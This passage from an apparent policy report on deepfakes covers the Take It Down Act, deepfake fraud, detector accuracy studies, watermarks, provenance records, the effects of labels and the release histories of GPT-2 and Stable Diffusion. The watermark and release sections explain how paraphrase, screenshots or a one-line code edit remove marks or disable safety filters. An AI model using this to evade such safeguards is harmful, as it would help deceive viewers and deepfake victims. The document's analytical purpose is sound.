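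The other part binds platforms, which Congress gave a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to offer a way to report such images. They must remove a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The agency's advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) confirms that this covers deepfakes. However, the statute only requires reasonable efforts to find known *identical* copies. A generator can produce a slightly different picture in seconds, and the victim would then have to report that one too.

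Much of what Grok made probably falls outside the Act. The Act's definition of an intimate image covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't meet it. For pictures that do, prosecutors would have to decide whether the publisher was the user who typed the request or the company whose account posted the result.

The FTC enforces the platforms' duties. The week before enforcement began, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On the first day of enforcement, it opened a site for complaints (FTC, 2026). The next day, it warned 12 companies that offered nudifiers.

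Those 12 letters show how awkwardly the Act fits such companies. The FTC wrote that they seemed to lack a process for victims to request removal, but said this was not a formal finding. It did not object to the tools, because the Act doesn't regulate them. A nudifier could apparently meet the FTC's complaint by adding a request form and answering it within two days. Other laws, such as the EU's ban, now regulate the tools directly.

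In late September the FTC was still asking victims to come forward, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have taken any platform to court. Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act, and in April 2026 a man in Ohio became the first person convicted under it, after pleading guilty to publishing digital forgeries and other crimes. This supports Ball's view that punishing distributors is workable, at least if police can find them.

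### How the Act differs from Citron's proposal

Citron proposed limiting Section 230's protection to services with reasonable moderation practices. Congress never adopted that limit, and the Take It Down Act left the protection in place.

Citron told the committee that websites inviting men to post nude pictures of former partners enjoyed immunity even while encouraging the abuse. Under her proposal, a victim could have sued such a site over how it operated. The Take It Down Act lets the site stay open if it removes each picture within 48 hours of a request. The victim has to find the picture first, and she can't sue the site under the Act if it ignores her request.

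The Act is better for victims in one respect, because filing a request is free. Citron had testified that most victims couldn't afford to sue, although she expected more lawyers to take such cases for a share of the damages if platforms were liable. The 48-hour limit also avoids Nunes's objection that everything would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", because both platforms and regulators can tell whether a deadline has been missed.

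Neither approach was designed for a platform that makes the images itself, as Grok did. Citron explained that the operators of revenge-pornography sites were immune because they did not create or help create the content. xAI therefore has a weaker claim to immunity than Facebook had with the Pelosi clip, and the victims' suits may show how much weaker.

### Free-speech objections

Critics of the Act mostly accept the criminal part and object to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that 48 hours is too short to check whether a report is true, so platforms will delete posts without checking, perhaps with crude automatic filters. The Act protects platforms that wrongly remove something in good faith, but it sets no penalty for false reports and no procedure for people to contest the removal of their posts. Someone could use a false report to remove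 lawful pornography, news photographs or a picture that merely embarrasses them.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse and had Citron as vice president in 2019, made a similar complaint. It welcomed the new criminal offense but called the removal provision highly susceptible to misuse. Critics also worried about selective enforcement. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

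Supporters reply that a valid request has to identify the image and include a signed, good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent. They also point out that if a platform wrongly deletes a lawful nude picture, somebody can usually post it again later, but a victim can't recall a picture that thousands of people have saved. This argument is persuasive for images of private people but weaker for images of public figures, because the removal duty, unlike the crime, has no exception for matters of public concern.

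Courts have been more willing to uphold laws on intimate images than laws on political deepfakes. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images even under strict scrutiny, the test that California's election law failed. But that case concerned genuine pictures, and the court relied on the harm to privacy. A fake reveals nothing private, so a defender of the Take It Down Act would have to rely more on the harm to the victim's dignity, safety and work. Drafting also matters. xAI has sued to block Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudifiers, and Masnick, who condemns such apps, argues on Techdirt that the ban is far too broad.

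The NO FAKES Act, a proposal to protect voices and likenesses more generally, has met the same objections. It would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and would make platforms remove unauthorised copies after a notice. In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that fits this description. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, several senators had raised First Amendment concerns but said they thought these could be resolved before a vote of the full Senate. The bill would cover far more speech than the Take It Down Act, because a copied voice can appear in a song, a documentary or political satire.

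### Fraud by voice and video

The early evidence of voice-clone fraud was one insurer's account of the 2019 theft from a British energy firm. Ajder and colleagues report that the head of the firm thought he was paying a Hungarian supplier, and that the criminals then moved the money through accounts elsewhere. The insurer, Euler Hermes, said the voice had copied the German chief executive's accent and way of speaking. Without a recording, it remains possible that the caller was a skilled human impressionist.

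On 28 January 2020 the FTC held a public workshop on voice cloning in Washington. Some speakers described patients who record their voices before an illness takes their speech, so that a computer can later speak for them. A Justice Department lawyer explained how cloning could help criminals defraud or extort people by phone. In its announcement of the workshop, the FTC named two likely frauds, a call from a supposed relative who needs money and a call from a supposed chief executive.

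A fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, confirmed the forecast about executives. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and the company confirmed that they had used fake voices and images. The evidence is much stronger than in the 2019 case because the employee, the police and the company agree.

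The employee doubted a written message, but the video persuaded him because he relied on familiar faces to check it. Calling the officer's usual number would have exposed the fraud without anyone having to detect a deepfake, and requiring a second person to approve large transfers might have done so too.

Americans reported almost $21 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2025, the first year in which its annual report separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for about $893 million, or a little over 4 percent of the total. That figure leaves out victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic. It also includes frauds that used AI in other ways, for instance to write messages or as the supposed secret of an investment scheme. The share lost to deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 4 percent.

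Ordinary impersonation remains very profitable. In 2024 the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, usually in writing. Some of the money lost to cloned voices would otherwise have been lost to such emails. The marginal risk from AI is therefore smaller than the total for AI-related fraud, but it is probably not small, since Arup's employee doubted the email until a deepfaked video call persuaded him.

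The FTC has mostly regulated the deception rather than the technology. In 2024 it banned the impersonation of businesses and government agencies, with or without AI, and proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to change the rule to address advertising systems that help such scams reach people, according to Newsroom America. Chesney and Citron expected the tools to spread no matter what anyone did. If they were right, acting against the channels that carry a scam should be more useful than acting against the voice software.

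### The forecast of a market-moving fake

Citron's forecast of a fake chief executive on the eve of a share offering was more specific than a general warning about fraud, and no well-documented case had matched it by December 2026.

The closest case is the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Investors reacted before the denial, as Citron predicted, but share prices recovered almost at once. The picture also showed no executive and concerned no particular company. In 2019 someone used what looked like a synthetic portrait to pose as a Bloomberg journalist, "Maisy Kinsley", and contacted investors betting against Tesla shares. Ajder and colleagues report that several of them thought the account wanted personal information. This was an attempt to gather information, and it did not move Tesla's share price.

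Older hoaxes show that the forecast was plausible even without AI. In August 2000 a man issued a false press release saying the chief executive of Emulex, an American technology company, had resigned and the company would restate its earnings. The shares lost about 60 percent of their value within minutes and recovered most of it the same day. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the stock market fell briefly.

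Both hoaxes relied on a trusted channel for their credibility. A video of an executive posted by an unknown account doesn't have that advantage, which may be why nobody has succeeded with one. Fraudsters can also take money from the public more easily with fake videos of well-known people recommending an investment, which don't need to move a share price. Citron's scenario remains possible, and an offering is an unusually good moment for it, but under the marking scheme used for the other forecasts it is not borne out.

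### Why sexual images came first

The Take It Down Act was the first federal law to restrict what people and platforms do with deepfakes. Earlier federal laws on deepfakes only required research and reports.

The obvious explanation is that the victims could be identified and could speak for themselves. Elliston Berry, a Texas pupil, was 14 when a classmate used an AI tool to make nude pictures of her and her friends in 2023. Cruz said Snapchat left the pictures up for months, until his office intervened. Berry campaigned for the bill, and Melania Trump, the First Lady, supported it. Election deepfakes have no comparable witnesses, since nobody can prove that a fake changed a particular voter's choice.

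But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ayyub and Martin were named victims too, and Congress heard about both in 2019, six years before the Act. Both were foreigners, and many members may have thought their cases were rare. Victims became politically powerful once there were many of them, including in members' own districts. By 2024 pupils in those districts were making fakes of classmates. In January that year, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift also spread on X, where one post drew about 47 million views before the company removed it.

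Victims of deepfake fraud, such as Arup and elderly people who pay someone posing as a grandchild, are also identifiable. Yet Congress has passed no deepfake fraud law of similar prominence. It had less need to, since wire fraud was already a federal crime whatever tool the criminal used. The law had a real gap for sexual images, as Citron had told Heck, but a much smaller one for fraud.

Party interest may also have mattered. A ban on election deepfakes restricts legislators' own campaigns, which by 2026 were spending heavily on AI-made advertisements, whereas few politicians want to defend a right to publish fake nudes of teenagers. The earlier state laws had also given Congress a tested model to extend for sexual images, but it had none for elections.

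These explanations are hard to separate because sexual images had all of the advantages. They do suggest why Congress acted first on fakes that harm the person shown, even though it had heard most about fakes that would deceive the public.

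## Detection, labels and provenance records

China, the EU and several American states chose disclosure rules for fakes that deceive viewers, so somebody has to tell the viewer when AI made or altered a file. That person or company first has to know. The creator can tell them, but software can also find out in three ways that people often confuse. Detection means judging from the file itself whether AI made or altered it. A watermark is a signal that the maker of an AI tool places in its output so that software can later recognise it. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, recording where it came from and how people edited it.

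### How each method works

A developer builds a detector by training a neural network on two large collections of files, one real and one fake, until it gives the fakes higher scores. The developer then picks a threshold above which the software flags a file. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. The detector relies on whatever traces happen to separate the two collections, such as a blurred edge where a program pasted a face. A new generator may leave different traces, and a social media platform that compresses a video can erase the traces the detector learned.

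Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A watermark is a signal that the toolmaker plants in the output, for example in an image's pixels, so detecting it doesn't require guessing about traces. Google DeepMind designed its SynthID watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

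Text has no pixels to alter, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In one well-known design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can repeat the division and count the favoured tokens. In ordinary text, about 50 percent of tokens are favoured. If the figure for watermarked text were 65 percent, a 200-token passage would contain about 130 favoured tokens, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would contain that many by chance. A 40-token passage would contain about 26, and about one unmarked passage in 25 would contain at least that many. This is why the EU's code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, and why a short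 extract from a long watermarked document may be impossible to identify. Paraphrasing or translating the text replaces the words and so removes the signal.

A provenance record is a signed log of how a file was made and edited. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera that supports the format takes a picture, it records facts such as the time and the device, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that also supports the format, the program adds an entry and signs again. A viewer's software then recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signatures. If anyone has changed the picture without recording the change, the fingerprints won't match.

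A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but the signer may still be wrong. In 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign a picture that another device had produced, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for that model. More often, the provenance record is lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many platforms discard attached data when they process an upload.

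| | Detection | Watermark | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Only the person checking | The maker of the AI tool | Every device, program and platform that handles the file |
| What a positive result shows | The file resembles known fakes | A particular company's tool probably produced it | Who signed the file and what they declared |
| What defeats it | New generators, compression | Paraphrase, short extracts, tools that add no mark | Screenshots, platforms that delete the data |
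| What a negative result shows | Little, unless the detector knows the generator | Only that the checker found no mark it recognises | Nothing, since most genuine files have no record |

Detection is the only one of the three methods that works without the forger's cooperation, and the only one whose accuracy researchers have tested at length on files from the internet.

### Doermann's forecast and the tests that followed

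Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee in 2019 that detectors reliably caught only the output of particular programs and would become less effective. According to the hearing transcript, he called them "point solutions" and expected the wider problem to "get much worse before it gets much better". His *Statement for the Record* (2019) added that even a trained eye would soon be unable to tell real from fake, and that the race between forgers and detectors might never end. Citron doubted at the same hearing that automatic filters would ever really work. Stanford HAI's *Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (November 2020) predicted that people who make fakes would probably keep the upper hand over people who investigate them.

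The first large test came a year after the hearing. Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let it alter their faces, swapped faces using several methods and released more than 100,000 clips for training. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition that followed, which 2,114 teams entered. The final test used 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen. Half of them were fake, and half of all the clips came from the internet rather than from Facebook's actors.

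Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best entry classified 65.18 percent of the hidden clips correctly. The leading model on the public clips had reached 82.56 percent average precision, a related measure. The winner's results show that the difference came from the videos taken from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues ranked entries by log loss, an error score that penalizes confident mistakes. A program that answers "50 percent" for every clip scores 0.69. The winner scored 0.20 on Facebook's own videos but 0.66 on the internet ones, barely better than that program.

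Dolhansky and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.734, so training on videos of actors had helped the software somewhat in detecting fakes made by strangers. Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said even an imperfect system could deter less skilled forgers.

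Four years later, TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, collected files that journalists and social media users had flagged as possible fakes. The resulting dataset, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. When well-known open-source detectors were run on these files, their AUC was on average 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on the academic datasets their developers had used. One video detector that had scored 0.96 on its own test data scored 0.63 on the new files, and another scored 0.50.

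The detectors' accuracy dropped by 31 percent on videos in which some faces were fake and others real, because most detectors are designed for videos that are entirely real or entirely fake. Accuracy was also much lower on speech with music behind it, and forgers often add music. Commercial products did better, but the best reached only 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure is slightly inflated because Chandra and colleagues had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

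Trained people did better still. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the files and disagreed with the first label less than 10 percent of the time, mostly about whether to call a file "unknown". As well as examining the files, the labellers searched for the original recording, checked who had published it and read professional fact-checks. Doermann's fear about the trained eye may be right, but investigators would still have these other methods.

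In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real pictures that somebody had called fake. Three of the detectors came from DARPA's second forensics programme. One classified every fake video as real, and the other two did worse than chance on images. Lin and colleagues suggest that the programme trained them on a narrow range of generators, and that nobody may have updated them since it ended. Doermann had described this weakness. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos.

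Four commercial products scored about 0.95 on images. General-purpose chatbots were also competitive. GPT-5 scored 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos, the highest video score in the test. Lin and colleagues think this may be partly because such models can look up information online, which is closer to what TrueMedia's labellers did than to forensic analysis. But most of the videos were fake, and no commercial tool classified the videos more accurately than a program that calls everything fake. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 percent, while four of the tools tested were below 65 percent.

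Published video detectors perform close to chance on clips from newer generators. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), three standard video classifiers averaged between 0.52 and 0.57 on clips from commercial generators such as Sora and Kling. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine generators continue each one from its first frame. Seven older detectors that had scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on public test data averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on the new clips.

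Liang and colleagues also simulated the effects of sharing a video. Detectors they had configured from models trained for detection caught 46 percent of the fakes before sharing and 1.4 percent after the full simulation. Doermann had warned Congress that compression could weaken detection. Human reviewers recognised only 53 percent of clips from commercial generators as AI-made.

The most recent test, *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), used 10,800 clips of invented politicians, generated with eight freely downloadable models, and 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House and the US Senate. Published detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.78. Their developers had set the alarm threshold to flag 5 percent of real videos, but the detectors flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 percent of the real political footage.

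| Test | Published detectors, AUC on video | Best AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020 | Not tested | 0.73 |
| Chandra and colleagues, 2024 files | 0.50–0.63 | 0.82, after retraining on similar files |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.85, a general-purpose chatbot |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.44–0.57 | No kind of detector was consistent |
| Cakiroglu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.45–0.78 | 0.94, the researchers' own detector |

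These rows don't form a trend, because each test used different and often deliberately difficult files. But they support Doermann's forecast about point solutions, since detectors in every later test lost much of their accuracy on material unlike their training data.

The right-hand column shows that developers can recover much of the loss by retraining their detectors. But the 0.94 comes from researchers testing their own detector, and a detector that needs constant retraining will always be weakest against the newest generator.

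### Why an accurate detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose users upload a million files to a platform and 1,000 of them are fake. A detector that correctly classifies 99 percent of the fake files and 99 percent of the real ones would catch 990 fakes, but it would also flag 9,990 real files. Only about 9 percent of the 10,980 flagged files would be fake.

The general formula is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

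where $p$ is the share of uploads that are fake, $s$ the share of fakes that the detector catches and $f$ the share of real files that it wrongly flags. When fakes are rare, $f$ matters far more than $s$. To make half of its alarms correct, the platform in the example would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one real file in 1,000. The false-alarm rates that Cakiroglu and colleagues measured were more than 100 times higher. At 10.6 percent, the platform would flag about 106,000 real files, and fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every fake.

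Dolhansky and colleagues wrote that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake in realistic conditions. At a rate of one in a million, a 99 percent accurate detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every correct one. Sexual and fraudulent deepfakes may be much more common on some services, where a larger share of alarms would be correct.

The same detector is far more useful to someone who already has a reason to be suspicious. If a journalist thinks a leaked clip is as likely to be fake as real, an alarm from the 99 percent detector raises the probability that it is fake to 99 percent. Doermann wanted platforms to run detectors on everything at upload, so that reviewers would have a report before anyone complained. Detectors are now fast enough for this, since typical entries in the 2020 competition needed about 3.6 seconds per clip on one graphics processor. But reviewers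 who received thousands of false alarms a day could learn to ignore the correct ones, and a platform that acted on every alarm automatically would mislabel thousands of honest people's clips. A politician can also cite a false alarm as proof that a genuine recording is fake.

### Provenance records and text marks in use

A watermark or signed record avoids most of these false alarms, but its usefulness depends largely on how many toolmakers and platforms take part. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, though The Next Web describes adoption as uneven. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph by default. In May 2026 OpenAI arranged to add Google's SynthID watermark to its images and previewed a tool for checking them.

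Platforms have done less with provenance records than toolmakers have. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. This was a single test of one video, so it can't show how often platforms preserve these records, and it took place before the European rules took effect.

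Even a platform that reads provenance metadata can misinterpret it. In 2024 Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata recorded the use of AI tools. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and Meta changed it to "AI info". The metadata had been accurate, but a short label couldn't distinguish an invented scene from a lightly retouched photograph.

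Companies have more recently begun marking text, which few did before EU law required it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The company said the watermark adds no hidden characters, costs nothing extra and can't identify a person, organisation or conversation. It indicates only how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. Anthropic applies its marking worldwide, and other companies that signed the EU's code are to introduce their own watermarks.

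Critics argued that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is partly why the drafters set the 200-token minimum. Bontcheva had a stake in the code and Anthropic in its product, but outsiders can test the claim by asking readers to compare marked and unmarked answers without telling them which is which.

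Text watermarks could help in a case like the Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write almost 100 news stories. An editor at a small newspaper could have checked a submission before printing it if OpenAI had marked the text, the operators had not reworded it, and the editor had access to OpenAI's detector. But the operators could have switched to a downloadable model. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose such models for their test because the models' output carries no mark that a detector could rely on, and they note that users of one open image generator could disable its watermark by editing a single line of code.

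### What labels do to belief

A mark in a file doesn't help most viewers until somebody turns it into a label they can see. Experiments suggest that these labels change what people believe, though often in ways the rule-makers didn't intend.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large. Participants seemed to assume that a machine had written the whole item without supervision, so a more precise label might do less damage. The experiment used text, and a label on a realistic video could have a different effect.

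This result gives honest publishers a reason not to disclose, because readers believe an accurate item less when it is labeled, and fewer people may read it. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know AI made something.

Labels also affect the files that don't have them. In a 2020 experiment on fact-checking, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People found the unmarked false headlines slightly more believable, apparently because they took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked. The effect vanished when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Lin and colleagues worry that AI labels and provenance records could have the same effect, reassuring users about misleading content merely because it is unmarked.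 The slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi, for example, would have no AI mark because no AI tool made it.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow gave some Americans a general warning about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warning didn't make people better at spotting fakes, but it did make them more likely to think that a real video was fake. Chesney and Citron predicted this drawback of public education when they described the liar's dividend, although in this experiment people doubted real videos without a politician denying anything.

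A label that viewers see and believe can still fail to undo the harm. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, after warning some of them that the video was fake. The video still influenced judgements of guilt, even among people who accepted the warning. Doermann had also noticed that people kept sharing prominent fakes after they had been thoroughly discredited.

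All of these experiments took place in surveys, usually with a single exposure and attentive participants. On a busy feed, viewers may overlook a label, which would reduce both its benefits and its side effects. The EU's labels began to appear only in August 2026, and nobody has yet measured their effect on the public.

### Why governments chose disclosure anyway

Lawmakers turned to disclosure before almost any of this evidence existed. When Yvette Clarke proposed mandatory watermarks in June 2019 and China required labels that November, researchers knew something about the effects of fact-checkers' warnings but very little about how people respond to being told that AI made a file. Facebook's competition had not yet ended.

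Disclosure was attractive for practical and political reasons that had little to do with its measured effects. A company can add a line of text or a signal far more easily than it can judge a million uploads. Disclosure doesn't require officials to decide what is true, and in the United States a label seemed safer under the First Amendment than a ban. Companies could also support it without giving up a product.

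There is also a good case for labels and provenance records on the merits. Most people who use AI tools aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a standard label lets them show a reconstruction or a dubbed interview without misleading the audience. A shared technical format lets a newspaper verify a photograph quickly. If most honest tools mark their output, investigators can concentrate on unmarked material. These benefits don't depend on forgers cooperating, so the common objection that criminals won't label their fakes doesn't refute the case.

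That complaint refutes the larger claim that disclosure protects elections or prevents fraud. The criminals who deceived Arup would not have labelled their video call, and most AI campaign videos in the 2026 midterms carried no disclaimer even though their sponsors operated openly. Requiring labels can also restrict speech, as the ruling on California's parody labels showed. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' warnings that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement in Europe.

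The strongest use of these methods may be to sign genuine recordings, as Watts recommended in 2019. A government that signs its own footage has a reason to keep the record intact, so the scheme doesn't depend on forgers labeling their fakes. It also fits Pennycook's finding that marking true items removes the undue trust that unmarked items otherwise gain. But people may start to treat unsigned recordings as suspect. A bystander who films police violence on an old phone will have no provenance record, and an official could cite its absence to deny that the recording is genuine.

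## Restricting the tools: release decisions and developers' duties

Labels and removal requests apply only after someone has made a fake. At the June 2019 House hearing, Chris Stewart raised an earlier point of control when he asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open-source, meaning that anyone may download and change the code. He said that if not, the government had to act at once, because the code would be everywhere within two or three years.

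Doermann replied by talking about detection (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). He said that MediFor, the forensics programme he had run at DARPA, was open by "a conscious decision" and would present its work at a conference in Long Beach that month. Adversaries might learn from it, he said, but they would learn anyway, and users needed the tools. He therefore thought "these types of things" should be open-source, and noted that the same deep learning lies behind the fakes. When Stewart asked whether his main reason was that adversaries would get access anyway, Doermann added that people needed to be able to use the tools and decide for themselves. Stewart accepted the answer with some hesitation, mainly the part about adversaries.

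It isn't clear whether "these types of things" included programs that make fakes. The argument about users works well for a detector but poorly for a face-swapping program, which few people need for self-defence. The argument about adversaries did fit face-swapping in 2019, because the code had been on GitHub for more than a year. Doermann told another member, Rick Crawford, that a high school student with a gaming computer could download free software and train it overnight. But the strength of "they will get it anyway" depends on how long the adversary would need and how much it would cost. OpenAI had been testing this with its text generator GPT-2 since February.

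### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable prose. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the larger ones, along with the training data and training code. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

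Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI had learned or done |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced the model and its reasons for holding back |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with selected researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
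| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a detector for its output |

OpenAI looked for misuse on public forums and gave four research institutions early access. Jack Clark, the congressional witness, co-wrote OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI had seen people discuss misuse, less often as the year went on, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out.

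The partners found some grounds for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's news stories were, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and got usable propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

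OpenAI released the full model anyway. The 774-million version, already public, had scored 6.72 in the Cornell test, so the last step added little credibility. The 355-million version had scored 6.07. OpenAI was judging marginal risk, and its decision shows a weakness of releasing in steps. If each version is only slightly better than the last, every step can look harmless even when the total improvement is large.

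Many researchers disliked the policy from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since "too dangerous to release" made a good headline. In August two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They reasoned that others could do the same and that large language models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text, which is close to what Doermann had told Stewart.

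Two people without a laboratory matched the withheld model in six months for the price of a car. That supports Doermann's argument about adversaries, but a six-month delay is also long enough to build a detector and run a survey. The lack of evidence of misuse is harder to interpret. Caution may have helped, the danger may have been remote, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it, since competent state agencies don't plan their campaigns on public forums.

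The feared harm arrived years later through a closed product. In 2026, Iranian operators wrote fake news stories with ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could therefore see what they were doing and stop them, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it sold access to the model instead of publishing it. It said it could respond to misuse more easily if customers used the model through its servers, and that it also wanted the revenue. Both motives favored selling access, so the decision doesn't show how much weight the company gave to safety.

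### Image generators in 2022

Two years later, developers of image generators made different release decisions. OpenAI put DALL-E 2 behind a waiting list in April 2022 and filtered requests on its servers. In May Google announced a comparable system, Imagen, but declined to release it because of possible misuse. On 22 August the London company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, developed with academic researchers and the company Runway, as a file that anyone could download and run on a good home computer.

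Stable Diffusion came with a licence that forbade harmful uses and a filter that blacked out sexual pictures. The filter ran separately after each picture was generated, so users could switch it off by changing a line or two of code. The week the model was released, TechCrunch reported that people on the forum 4chan, where an early copy had leaked, were already using it to make nude pictures of celebrities.

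Users then adapted the model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. By late 2022 hobbyists could do this at home to teach Stable Diffusion a particular person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to reproduce identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Making one took about 20 pictures and 15 minutes, far less than the early face-swapping tools had needed.

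Two other studies connect open models to abuse more directly. The analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudifier services in September 2023 and named open image models as the main reason for the industry's growth. That year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, examined 11,108 AI-made pictures from one dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them illegal. Its analysts noted that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, so no company would see their requests.

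Neither study can show how much abuse there would have been if Stability AI had kept its model private. Someone else might have published one within a year, and nudifiers had existed since DeepNude in 2019. But the argument that people would have got the tool anyway is weaker here than for face-swapping code. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the market price of the computing for the first version at about $600,000, twelve times the estimated cost of copying GPT-2. Few hobbyists could have paid that, so a company's decision to publish affected when they got the tool.

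Stability AI tried to correct the problem in November 2022 by releasing a second version trained on data from which it had removed most explicit pictures. Users complained that it drew people badly. Many kept using version 1.5, which Runway had published the month before, and neither company could recall the copies people had already saved.

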